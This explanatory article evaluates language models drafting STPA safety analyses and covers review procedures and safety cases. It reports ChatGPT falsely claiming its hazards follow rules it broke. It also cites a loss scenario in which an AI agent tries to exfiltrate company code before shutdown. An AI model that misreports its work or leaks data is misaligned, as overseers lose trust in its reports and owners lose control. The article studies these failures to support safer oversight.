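
- the satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions;
- it enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit;
- it cannot collect or return the data its mission requires.

ChatGPT reached some of the humans' results only after repeated coaching and never reached others. After 22 prompts and 6,400 words, the session ended with two hazards, each stated in one sentence.

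| | A person learning STPA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of expert review | 1 to 3 | 22 |
| Time to do the task | 10 to 20 minutes, after 20 to 30 minutes of learning | About 120 minutes |
| Expert's time | 10 to 20 minutes | About 120 minutes |

Thomas concludes that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person, used about ten times as much of the expert's time, and made more errors. The human times seem to be typical ranges from his teaching, since the slides do not describe anyone doing the same task under the same conditions. They also leave out the time spent learning, which favours the person but is fair for someone who will do more than one analysis. With learning time included, ChatGPT took about two and a half to four times as long as a person.

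How ChatGPT responded to correction may matter more than the ratio. A person who learns that a hazard is wrong usually asks why, rereads the book and fixes related mistakes unprompted. ChatGPT made the smallest change that satisfied the request. Even when Thomas asked it to start over, it kept editing its first answer. It followed a rule from the Handbook when he pointed it out, then broke the rule again later in the session. General explanations did not help, and dictating changes word by word, which did, required the expert to already know the right answer.

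Thomas deliberately used simple prompts like those others had proposed, and did not try to find better ones. In this trial, having the rules in its input was not enough for ChatGPT to apply them. The trial covers one system, one part of the first step and one session, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT would have failed.

### Other attempts at framing

Kaya and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after testing ChatGPT and Gemini without human help. They used STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which studies how ordinary variations in work combine to cause problems. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's and closer to the requested format. But neither model reasoned about how the parts of the system affect each other, and neither followed up on its own answers to earlier prompts. The second failure matters in STPA because UCAs must be linked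 to the hazards already defined.

Human help seems to make a difference here too. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton interactively prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) on examples from healthcare and aviation. They came to a more favourable view, which they call exploratory. Sujan also worked on the less favourable study by Kaya and colleagues, so the difference is unlikely to come only from one group's attitude to AI.

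Extra training may help a model with the first step. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* describes training a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, further to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents describing how a planned system should operate. About 80% of what the model extracted was correct according to the study's reference analyses, and it found about 81% of what those analyses contained. These results are much better than Thomas's on a similar task. However, only 35 of the 134 documents were real. AI generated the other 99, which probably state their hazards more plainly and uniformly than real documents do. Extracting a hazard that a document implies is also easier than thinking of one that its writers overlooked.

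### Typical errors

Across these studies, the models' mistakes fall into a few recurring types.

| Error | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a component failure as a hazard | A malfunction of the satellite's thermal control | Thomas |
| Claiming to follow the rules | A reply says that its hazards follow the guideline when they do not | Thomas |
| Correcting only what someone points out | Related mistakes stay in the list, and old ones return | Thomas |
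| Copying old examples | Phrases come from papers that break the current rules | Thomas |
| Ignoring earlier steps | Later answers do not build on earlier ones | Kaya and colleagues |
| Misunderstanding the process | The inflow valve supposedly has no effect on the outgoing water | Diemert and Weber |
| Linking to the wrong hazard | A failure to engage the automatic brakes leads to aircraft flying too close together | *An LLM-Integrated Framework* |
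| Padding | General advice to monitor the temperature, when the question was whether an action is dangerous | Diemert and Weber |

People make several of these mistakes too. The Handbook warns against confusing hazards with component failures because beginners do this, and the published braking analysis that Qi and colleagues used as a baseline contains the same mistake. A model that uses STPA's vocabulary without its method is no worse than the team that Thomas and Young audited, but it can produce far more text in the same time.

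Errors about rules and wording are fairly easy for a trained reviewer to spot. For example, a sentence that begins with a component's name is probably not a hazard, even if it is labeled as one. Errors about the process are harder to spot because the reviewer has to know how the water heater works. Thomas also notes that experienced STPA teachers know the usual human misunderstandings and how to clear them up, but could not work out why ChatGPT had misunderstood an instruction. Most of ChatGPT's results would have looked reasonable to someone without STPA training.

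### Why the verdicts differ

One study reports a 98% success rate, while another reports two hazards found in two hours. The results differ mainly because the studies gave the models different tasks.

| Study | Model | What people supplied | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT with GPT-3 | The control structure, the hazard and the guideword | A yes or no, with reasons |
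| *An LLM-Integrated Framework* | GPT-4o | Losses, hazards, a diagram and examples | UCAs and loss scenarios |
| Qi and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | The name of the system, and in the best arrangement an expert's work on every answer | Each step up to the UCAs |
| Thomas | ChatGPT in 2024 | The Handbook and the name of the system | Losses and hazards |
| Kaya and colleagues | ChatGPT and Gemini | Prompts, but no help with the analysis | A stand-alone analysis |

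Suppose an analyst asks when it would be unsafe for the calendar agent from the earlier sections to send the update email, and supplies the hazard that private information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. The question gives the controller, the control action, the type of unsafe control action (UCA) and the hazard, so the model only has to supply a context, such as an email that mentions a medical appointment. If the analyst instead asks for an STPA of a calendar agent, the model has to work out that privacy matters, that colleagues are stakeholders and that sending the email is a control action. A mistake in any of these carries over into the later steps. For example, the model might wrongly list "the language model hallucinates" as a hazard, and then write dozens of well-formed UCAs that all trace back to it.

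Mylius argues that STPA suits language models better than open-ended analysis does because it breaks the work into defined tasks. This is a good reason to use a model in STPA's third step, but a weaker reason to use one in the first two, where people decide what those tasks will be.

The two studies also used different standards. Thomas checked whether each hazard followed the Handbook's rules, while the annotators of GPT-4o's output judged whether each item was correct and useful. Swapping the standards would probably reverse both verdicts. A thermal malfunction is a real problem for a satellite, so the annotators might well have judged it correct and useful, and the broken-wing scenario would have failed a strict reading of the Handbook.

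The same output can score very differently depending on the measure, as a study of another hazard analysis method shows. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, fill in hazard and operability worksheets from a plant diagram. The text was more than 86% similar to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Two sentences can share nearly all their words but differ on whether a valve is open, so a high similarity score mostly shows that the model has learned to write in the style of a safety engineer.

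Siddique doubts that any benchmark can settle how well language models carry out STPA. The severity of a fault depends on where people use the system, nobody can confirm before deployment that a list of hazards is complete, and five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same machine. These obstacles apply equally to judging human analysts and do not rule out useful comparisons. Judges who do not know which analyses came from people could check whether hazards follow STPA's rules, whether causes are physically possible and whether one analysis contains serious scenarios that another lacks. None of the five studies reports such a blind comparison.

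Scores for a finished document also leave out what people learn by producing it. In a discussion of generative AI in safety work, the University of York argues that the value of a safety analysis often lies in the insight engineers gain into their system, which nobody can judge from the result alone. A model could therefore produce an excellent list of hazards while leaving the engineers with a poorer understanding of their design. But Diemert and Weber found that arguing with ChatGPT's reasons made them think harder. The effect on engineers' understanding probably depends on whether they work through the model's answers or just file them.

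### The age of the evidence

GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, though *An LLM-Integrated Framework* presented GPT-4o as OpenAI's latest model with vision. Thomas expected ChatGPT to improve and did not predict when it would be good enough. His trial is therefore weak evidence of whether a current model would confuse a thermal malfunction with a hazard. Models have become much better at following long instructions, and a current one would probably apply the Handbook's wording rules within a few attempts.

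The available results from newer models are similar. Tetteh and colleagues ran their drafting tool on a description of the tool itself and checked how many of the 29 rules they wanted the analysis to recover appeared in the output. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair of models recovered 15. A program counted the rules by searching for characteristic phrases, so the result shows that stronger models raise more of the relevant topics, but not that experts would accept what they wrote. No safety engineer judged the STPA requirements that GPT-5 wrote for Hong and colleagues' medical agent either.

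In studies of related methods, experts have reviewed the output of somewhat newer models. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse possible human errors during a steam generator leak in a nuclear plant. Two specialists in the method independently reviewed the analysis, and the model showed substantial knowledge of the field. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared hazard analyses and safety requirements from language models with those of experienced engineers, and concluded that the models work better as aids than as replacements. *SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment that could make such comparisons more regular, though it does not cover STPA.

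STPA experts do not seem to have judged a full analysis by a 2026 model in any published trial. Based on evidence from newer models, the errors of form seen in 2023 and 2024 have probably become much rarer, and models can probably now complete most of an analysis that people have framed. It is less certain how well models can frame an analysis themselves, because framing requires knowledge of the particular system as well as of the rules. Someone who asks for the hazards of a calendar agent may not mention that its listing tool returns the full details of every event, or that the user's manager reads the emails. Even a better model cannot take these facts into account unless it has a way to obtain them.

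In all five studies, the model worked from what people put in the prompt. Current models can also run as agents that read a system's code and documents and question its users, so they could find some of the missing facts themselves. Giving a model this access would test framing more fairly than the satellite trial did, because ChatGPT had a handbook and the name of a system in that trial but no satellite to examine.

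## Setting up and checking a model that drafts the analysis

A model can draft a long, fluent STPA in minutes, and an engineer then has to check it. How well the check works depends largely on what the team decides beforehand: which parts the model writes, which parts ordinary software controls, and whether the engineer thinks about the system before or after reading the draft.

### The reviewer as a controller

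After the satellite trial, Thomas applied STPA to the arrangement he had just used. In his control structure, a facilitator (an STPA expert who guides the work) controls ChatGPT by instructing it, correcting it and accepting its results. ChatGPT sends back its proposed results, the conclusions of its own review, and assurances that the results are sound. All three reach the facilitator through the same channel, but only the results are evidence of quality, because the other two are ChatGPT's opinion of its own work.

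The facilitator can act unsafely by giving incomplete instructions, leaving errors uncorrected, or accepting wrong or incomplete results. Thomas suggests several causes for uncorrected errors.

| Part of the control loop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Results arrive fast and in bulk, so the facilitator falls back on quick rules of thumb and flags only obvious or familiar mistakes |
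| Process model | The facilitator believes that ChatGPT understands the common mistakes because it can list them |
| Feedback | ChatGPT recites the Handbook's warnings correctly, then wrongly claims to have heeded them |

An experienced facilitator may trust a model's draft too much because it is cleanly worded. A person who avoids the usual beginners' mistakes has probably understood the method, but a model can avoid them and still misunderstand the system.

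Thomas asks how teams will mitigate these problems but doesn't answer. He says most proposals assume that pairing ChatGPT with a person combines the strengths of both, and warns that it could combine their weaknesses instead.

Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, supports his concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Correcting an STPA takes a lot of effort, because a change to one hazard affects every entry linked to it.

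*Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models trust other software too much, and summarises the research on people doing the same. It distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. A reviewer of an STPA makes an error of commission by accepting a bad UCA, and an error of omission by not noticing that a controller is missing. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because the draft contains no faulty sentence for the reviewer to notice. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase it, unless checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

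### A tool that leaves the structure to code

The drafting tool that Tetteh and colleagues published in July 2026 gives some of the work to fixed code. The engineer supplies a short description of the system and a list of candidate control actions. The tool then works as follows:

1. The model proposes losses, hazards, and a control structure with controllers and their control actions.
2. Code creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of UCA.
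3. The model fills each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies.
4. Code creates a further slot for each UCA, and the model fills it with a safety constraint.
5. Eight validators, which are simple programs that search the text, check the result. They look for missing links, vague words such as "timely", standards that are not on a reference list, and boasts such as "certification-ready".
6. If the engineer wishes, other models analyse the same system, and the tool reports where the analyses differ.
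7. An export gate refuses to produce a PDF or send an email while errors remain, unless the engineer writes a justification for overriding it.

The tool also logs every call to a model, along with the model's version, settings and instructions at the time. An engineer can review the draft after every step or run the whole sequence unattended.

This division of work is sensible because models can stop early or skip a type of UCA when working through a long list, and the slots prevent that. The export gate also addresses one of the hazards that Tetteh and colleagues found in their own tool, namely an emailed report with unresolved errors.

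The controls still have gaps. The tool accepts any text as a justification, even "OK". It always writes a plain-text report so that engineers can repair a failed analysis, but anyone can forward that file by hand. By default, the log stores only a hash of each prompt and reply, which can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but cannot restore a lost one. Teams that want to audit an analysis later should turn on full-text logging, unless the material is too sensitive to keep.

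The validators can also lead to a new kind of error, in which the model invents a number. They reject a constraint that says the calendar agent must notify attendees "in a timely manner", but accept "within 60 seconds", even if nobody has worked out how quickly attendees need to know. In that case, a placeholder telling the designers to choose a limit would be better, because it shows that the limit is undecided.

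The tool also stops at constraints and doesn't write loss scenarios, the fourth step of STPA. In the drone wargame, the largest gaps between the two human teams were in that step.

### What the tool's results measure

Tetteh and colleagues first tried the tool on three conventional systems: automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and automatic drone landing. They used five models, most of them now old. GPT-4o produced the fewest UCAs, averaging 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most, 183. The researchers describe this as a difference in thoroughness.

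The difference comes from the control structures. The code creates four slots for each control action, so the number of slots depends only on how many actions the model drew. An average of 45 slots corresponds to about 11 actions, and 183 to about 46. Claude Sonnet 4 may have found controllers that GPT-4o missed, or it may have split one braking command into four. A reviewer can't tell which from the totals and has to compare the diagrams.

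Filled slots can mislead in other ways. DeepSeek-V3 returned eight replies that the tool could not use, for example because they broke off early. The tool marked those slots "not applicable", and the reason is in the log. A reviewer who reads only the analysis might conclude that the model considered those cases and found no danger.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, had the opposite problem when it analyzed the tool itself. It filled 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable. A quarter of them, 39, are about whether an action stops too soon or lasts too long, which doesn't apply to one-off actions such as distributing a report. The model seems to have filled these slots simply because they were empty.

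#### Recovering the principles

In the self-analysis described in the previous section, a keyword search counted how many of the tool's 29 rules, or principles, each pair of models recovered. Twenty-one of the 29 cover how the model writes an analysis, such as giving every constraint a measurable condition. The other eight cover the system around the model, such as logging its calls.

| Pair of models | Writing principles found | Machinery principles found |
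|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The models had all 29 principles in their instructions, and most of the eight machinery principles are directions to "surface a UCA" for a particular problem. This weakens Tetteh and colleagues' conclusion that a capable model can derive those eight from the tool's design. The strong pair also recovered all eight for a second tool, which reviews code and whose description never mentions prompt injection. But one constraint for that tool requires it to treat outside text "as untrusted DATA", which repeats the instructions' wording and capitals.

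Without any principles, the weak pair found six of the eight problems, twice as many as with the full set of principles. This supports the claim that the problems are natural ones to find in such a tool, and undermines the explanation that the weak pair found only three because the models were not capable enough. Over three repeats the averages were closer, at 4.7 without the principles and 3.0 with them.

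An earlier trial had suggested the reverse, that the models found all eight only with the fullest set of principles. Tetteh and colleagues report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. It is therefore worth repeating a successful trial of a drafting tool before relying on it.

Keyword matching adds further uncertainty. As a control, Tetteh and colleagues ran the search on the three conventional systems, which contain no language model, and report that it found none of the eight machinery principles under the full instructions. That holds for the weak pair, but in their repeated runs with Claude Sonnet 4, the search found an average of 3.7 of the eight in analyses of the infusion pump. A pump also has logs and software versions, so finding these phrases does not reliably show that a model has recognised the problems of an AI tool. When GPT-4o and the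 keyword program judged the same analyses, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.39).

#### Behaviour under pressure

A separate experiment used 20 short requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a type of UCA. Tetteh and colleagues scored each response from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe).

| Instructions to the model | Mean score |
|---|---|
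| None | 1.03 |
| A general list of principles for being helpful, harmless and honest | 1.05 |
| The 21 writing principles | 1.85 |

The eight machinery principles brought no further gain, which is unsurprising because a single reply does not involve logs or exports.

Telling the model exactly what a good STPA entry requires is sound advice, because general appeals to honesty do little. But the experiment doesn't show that the resulting analyses are better at finding hazards. The same people wrote the principles and the scoring rules, so the score mainly measures whether the model follows their instructions. They acknowledge that no practising safety engineer has scored the analyses and call expert calibration the most important validation still missing.

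### The controller that nobody drew

Tetteh and colleagues describe their tool as complete by construction, but the calendar agent shows that it is complete only relative to the control structure the model drew.

Suppose the model draws two controllers, the user and the agent. The user makes requests and confirms changes, while the agent requests the list of events, updates events and sends emails. These five control actions have 20 slots, and the model fills them all. But it has left out the company that offers the agent. The company gives the agent access to tools, replaces the agent's underlying model and suspends the agent. These three control actions would have added 12 slots.

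| | The draft | With the company included |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 2 | 3 |
| Control actions | 5 | 8 |
| Slots | 20 | 32 |
| Slots filled | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent completeness | 100% | 63% |

The missing slots would have held some serious UCAs. The company might leave the agent running after people have reported leaks, or replace the model without testing how the new one treats private appointments. Either can lead to H-1, the leak of private information.

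None of the automatic checks would detect that the company is missing. The validators examine only entries that exist, and a check for hazards without any UCA would pass because the agent's emails already supply UCAs for H-1. The reviewer wouldn't see a gap either, because every cell in the report's table is filled.

A reviewer could catch a missing controller in a few minutes by reading the list of controllers before the code creates any slots, and asking who can switch the system off, who chose the model, and who is told when something goes wrong. It is much harder to notice once the reviewer is checking the wording of the fifteenth unsafe control action (UCA).

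The engineer's own description may cause the gap. Tetteh and colleagues tested three descriptions of their tool that named the same components in 66, 227 and 490 words. The resulting analyses contained 60, 48 and 80 UCAs respectively. The components were identical, so either the wording or chance changed how many control actions the models drew.

### Second opinions from other models

Running a second model to catch such gaps helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

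In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers or model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula divides the number of judges by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The nine models therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

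Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different errors. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method, pairs from different families had the higher rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so better models may not provide more independent second opinions.

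These studies used questions with fixed answers, whereas an STPA is open-ended. Tetteh and colleagues provide a little evidence closer to the task. When four models analysed the drafting tool, their combined results included 17 of the 21 writing principles and all eight machinery principles. Claude Sonnet 4 found the same number of each on its own.

If a team does use several models, it should keep everything that any of them finds and let a person sort it, because a majority vote can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A legal exam needs one answer per question, so correct answers that only a minority of models gave were of little use without a way to recognise them. In a hazard analysis, an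 engineer can read a UCA that only one model raised and decide whether it is real.

Measuring agreement between two drafts is also difficult. The tool's first version compared identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The current version compares words and matches 22% of UCAs between models, while a method that compares meanings matches 75%. A low score may therefore reflect only different wording. But a high score from comparing meanings may hide real differences, because most software that does this rates "brakes too early" and "brakes too late" as similar.

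Gorbett and colleagues describe a use for a second model that takes fewer resources. They give a model a claim and its opposite separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A reviewer could separately ask whether a UCA can lead to a hazard and whether it cannot. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The check missed the remaining errors because the models' wrong answers to the claim and its opposite were consistent.

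### When people should come in

Teams differ most in when a person first thinks independently. In the 2025 study of the hiking assistant, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o generate material for a modified STPA and kept human oversight for the critical steps. They warn of over-reliance and superficial analysis, which are both hard to avoid with 1,159 hazards to review. Reading each hazard once, at 30 seconds each, would take nearly ten hours. Merging them into 50 makes the list readable, but a rare hazard can be lost in a general one, so merging is also a critical step.

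Fraunhofer IKS puts the first checkpoint earlier. Its assistant supports a related method, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which rates hazards by severity and likelihood. The engineer describes the system, the model turns this into a list of what the system should do, and the engineer corrects the list before the model proposes any hazards. Fraunhofer IKS reports that, on a small manufacturing example, this workflow produced a better set of hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took experts less effort than workshops, but found less than experts working alone. For STPA, the equivalent checkpoint is the control structure.

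Siddique argues that even careful checkpoints come too late if the model writes first. The draft influences which kinds of problem reviewers consider relevant. They then spend their time verifying what it contains instead of looking for what it lacks, and doubt their own findings if the model did not make them too. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes also shorten the schedule. To compare ways of organising the work, Siddique assumes that a person alone finds 85% of safety issues and a model alone finds 65%.

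| Arrangement | Calculated share of issues found |
|---|---|
| The model drafts and a person reviews | 68% |
| The model only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| A person drafts and the model looks for gaps | 90% |

As Siddique says, these percentages come from assumptions, not from observing engineers. For the first arrangement, the calculation multiplies the reviewer's ability to find new issues by 0.8 for the narrower view, 0.3 for the time left to explore, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. By this calculation, the reviewer finds less than 9% of the issues the model missed.

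The calculation for the last arrangement also leaves out the shorter schedule, although Siddique's definition includes it. With the same factor of 0.6, the person writing first would find 51% of the issues and the total would fall to about 67%, no better than letting the model write first. Writing first therefore helps only if managers leave people enough time to do it, which seems a more useful conclusion than the ranking.

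The general direction is still plausible, since it fits the finding that people rely less on an AI if they commit to an answer first. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. Models have improved since that experiment, but reviewers still cannot easily tell which tasks are beyond them.

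Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, used STPA to study engineers who work with a language model. They found risks in how the tool behaves and in how people interact with it. They recommend training and fixed procedures for validating output, and call for tests of whether these measures work.

Teams can also go wrong by trusting a model too little. Thomas and Wagner (2026) consider both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering body SAE. (This is Carsten Thomas, not John Thomas of MIT.) They classify uses of a model by how independently it works, how much its output matters, and how easily people can inspect that output. On this scheme, filling a UCA slot is fairly safe, because the entry is short and an engineer can check it against the diagram. Drawing the control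 structure matters more because every later entry depends on it, and it is harder to check because its worst errors are omissions. An engineer who refuses all help may run out of time and skip the last slots, which a model would have filled adequately.

### A review procedure

This procedure suits a small team with one trained STPA analyst and someone who works with the system. People do the framing, code does the counting, and the model writes most of the first drafts of the UCAs.

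1. *Frame the analysis without the model.* The analyst and the colleague write down losses, hazards and controllers. A rough version is enough, but they should finish it before they see any output.
2. *Ask the model for its own version.* Give it the system description and any documents, but not the human version, which would steer it. Compare the two lists of controllers and control actions, and investigate every difference.
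3. *Approve the control structure.* Someone signs it before code creates any slots. If a later step reveals another controller, the team returns to this one and generates the missing slots.
4. *Have the model fill the slots.* Instruct it to leave a slot empty if no UCA makes sense, and to write "to be decided" instead of inventing a number. If a second model is available, add its findings to the list without a vote.
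5. *Check the empty slots.* Separate those with a real reason from those where the model returned nothing usable. Then look at a few slots that should probably be empty, such as questions about duration for one-off actions.
6. *Check the entries in short sessions.* At two minutes each, 183 UCAs take about six hours, which is too long for one sitting. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* suggests useful questions for each candidate: whether the components exist, whether the system can reach the state described, whether the chain of control is present, and whether the action violates a safety constraint. Hide the model's confidence ratings and its review of its own work until the engineer has decided.
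7. *Test the reviewer.* A colleague plants ten plausible errors in the draft and keeps a list of them. If the reviewer catches six of the ten and also finds 12 genuine errors, the draft probably contained about 20 genuine errors, and eight remain. The estimate is rough and covers only errors in what the model wrote, so the colleague should also delete a controller from a copy of the diagram and see whether anyone notices.
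8. *Write loss scenarios for the worst UCAs.* People who know the system should propose causes first, and the model can then suggest others. Remove the planted errors before this step.
9. *Keep a record of who did what.* For each entry, note whether a person or a model wrote it, who checked it and what they changed. Keep the prompts, the model's version and the hours spent on review.

The team should also decide in advance when to stop using the model. A beginner typically needs three rounds of expert review, so if the model's hazards or UCAs still break the same rules after three rounds, the analyst will probably finish sooner by writing them without the model.

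## What a safety case can claim from the analysis

After the review, the people who want to deploy the system may need a safety case to convince someone else, such as a customer or regulator, that it is safe enough. An STPA provides most of the structure for the argument but little of the evidence, and it cannot be used to estimate how often anything will go wrong.

### A constraint, its evidence and its owner

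Mylius describes a pattern for building a safety case from an STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context. This breaks down into claims that the system prevents each loss, then each hazard that could lead to it, and so on through the control actions, UCAs and loss scenarios. Each branch ends in evidence that a safeguard is in place or that the system meets a requirement.

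For the calendar agent, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for rearranging the meetings of one company's staff. A supporting claim is that private information does not leak (L-1), because the system does not send it to people who are not entitled to it (H-1). This depends partly on the agent's emails revealing no private details (UCA-2), which they don't because software hides all unrelated events from the agent before it writes. A reader can check that the software does this by inspecting the code and the test results.

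| UCA | Constraint | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1, no email | Every move leads to an email to each attendee | Tests in which the agent stops halfway through a change | The engineer in charge of the tools |
| UCA-2, revealing email | The email contains no private detail that its recipient may not see | A review of the masking software, and tests with private appointments | The privacy officer |
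| UCA-3, late email | The email goes out within the agreed time | Delays measured in service | The operations manager |
| UCA-4, unwanted move | The agent asks before it moves an event | Tests with events that the user wants to keep in place | The product manager |
| UCA-5, careless approval | The user sees the exact email and its recipients before confirming | A trial that counts how many planted leaks users catch | The interface designer |

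The last row needs evidence about people, which no test of the language model can provide.

The owners are an addition to Mylius's pattern. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They note that a safety case can assign responsibility for making, challenging and revising each claim. An owner also needs the authority to act. In one of Mylius's loss scenarios, a security team catches an AI agent trying to send a company's code to outsiders. The team delays the shutdown because research managers want the work finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. A safety case for that company could truthfully state that the security team is able to shut the agent down and still miss this problem.

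Kroll and colleagues describe a partial remedy used by engineers who keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new launches once a service exceeds that amount. Managers can usually still override the rule, but the engineers' culture deliberately discourages it. The calendar agent's deployer could likewise agree before launch to suspend the agent after a second confirmed leak in a month, so that the privacy officer does not have to win the argument for suspension each time.

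### Identified hazards and all hazards

An STPA can at most support the claim that the system controls every listed hazard, provided that the stated assumptions about labels, tools and users hold. It does not show that the list is complete. The safety case needs both claims, because preventing H-1 to H-4 prevents the losses only if no other hazard can cause them. For example, the calendar analysis did not include H-4, a user left with two events at the same time, until the third step.

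Mylius writes that the pattern can build confidence that a safety case has missed no causal factors. That claim seems too strong, because although somebody has to fill in every branch of the pattern, there is no branch for a hazard that nobody listed. The introduction to the *STPA Handbook* goes further and says that including software and human operators ensures that the analysis covers all potential causes of losses. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), concedes that nobody can ensure completeness in a process that is not mathematical.

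Kroll and colleagues point out that a period of use without accidents does not prove a safety claim true, although an accident proves it false. The safety case can also argue that the search for hazards was a good one, citing the analysts' training, the hours they spent, and what a second team or an attack exercise found. Even a competent search can miss a good deal. In the drone wargame, the defenders had anticipated only 10 of the 21 attacks.

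*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) sets a stricter standard. The argument's premises must guarantee its conclusion, and any exception must be recorded as a residual doubt, with reasons why its risk is negligible. Koopman, who writes about self-driving cars, objects that no such argument can cover a system in an open world that nobody can fully predict. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument can include things nobody fully understands, as long as it identifies them so that people can monitor them or knowingly accept the risk.

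An argument of this kind would include "the list of hazards is complete" as a premise. That is an improvement, because readers can see the premise and ask what supports it. But stating the premise does not reduce the doubt about whether it is true, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that this doubt is negligible.

### Why STPA gives no likelihoods

Many safety assessments place each hazard on a grid of severity and likelihood. STPA can rank hazards by severity, since stakeholders can say which losses are worst, but it leaves out likelihood. Its developers regard this omission as a strength. The Handbook quotes a typical aviation requirement, that an aircraft should lose all wheel braking on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. Engineers could check such a figure when brakes consisted of hardware with known failure rates, but software has no known failure rates, and engineers can infer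 little about a new system from experience with older ones.

Leveson's main evidence comes from comparing STPAs with official risk assessments. The assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. It counted only two safeguards, duplicate hardware and rigorous software development, and neither helps if the software's requirements are wrong. The STPA found realistic ways for the information to be lost, and did the same for every other failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable. In the second case, a naval vessel entered service based on its official assessment, while its STPA went unused. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that resembled one of the STPA's scenarios.

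Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from people testing their own method. Leveson also describes the helicopter scenarios as "relatively likely", which is a judgement of likelihood. Deciding where to spend money requires some such judgement, so Leveson proposes ranking by the strength of the available controls instead of by likelihood. The examples in this table apply that ranking to the calendar agent's leak.

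| Rank | Type of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design eliminates the cause | The agent never sees unrelated events |
| 2 | Design makes the cause less common | The calendar labels private events |
| 3 | The system detects the problem and limits the harm | Software checks each email before it goes out |
| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | The company tells users to read every draft |

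The ranking helps designers choose between safeguards and gives them a reason not to rely on the user's attention. A regulator can't use it to estimate how many leaks to expect in a year.

The argument against likelihoods also applies less well to language models than to other software. A language model usually chooses words with some randomness, so it may reveal a secret in one run but not in the next. Testers can estimate a failure rate for a fixed model and a fixed mix of inputs.

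### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose testers draw 300 situations at random from the agent's normal work, let it write the emails, and find no leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean emails in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of tests.)

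If the deployer's agents send 10,000 emails a day, a 1% leak rate means 100 leaks a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 tests are too few to show that.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the leak rate (95% confidence) | Leaks this allows at 10,000 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.00003% | 1 a year |

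A single leak among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for some time without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about even. At 10,000 emails a day, a clean record on 300 emails, taken alone, would give the agent only about an even chance of running for the next 43 minutes without a leak.

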